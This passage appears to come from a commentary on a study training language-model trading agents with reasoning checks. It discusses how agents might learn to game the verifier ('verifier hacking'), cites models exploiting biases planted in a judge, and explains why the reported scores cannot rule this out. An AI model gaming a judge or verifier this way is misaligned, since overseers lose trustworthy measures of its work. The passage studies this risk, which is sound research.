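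Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step to save computing costs, and they acknowledge that longer training might teach the agent to bypass the checks, which they call "verifier hacking". In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models took 68 to 478 training steps to begin exploiting six of the eight biases planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. If Trade-R1's batch size of 32 counts prompts, one pass through its year of training data takes roughly 110 steps. A short run could therefore end before the agent finds a weakness.

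We can't tell from the reported reasoning scores whether this happened, because the fixed and coupled rewards trained the agents to raise the same score used to evaluate them. We would expect a score of 0.97 both from an agent that had learned to reason well and from one that had learned what the judge scores highly. The low score after return-only training is more informative, since that agent had no incentive to raise or lower the judge's score. Grades from human experts or a judge from a different developer would help to distinguish better reasoning from gaming, although different judges can share the same biases.

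Sun and colleagues list several other limits. They used only months after the language model's training data ended, so that it couldn't remember the events it was tested on, but those months didn't include a falling market or a full market cycle. They also tried only one size of model and gave it only text. Because the market has just one history, they couldn't check whether a profitable trade had been a good decision at the time. A simulated market would allow this check, because researchers could set each stock's true expected return, generate news that partly reveals it, and draw as many price histories as they liked. They could then see whether agents trained with the reasoning checks choose stocks with higher expected returns, or only write better explanations for lucky picks.
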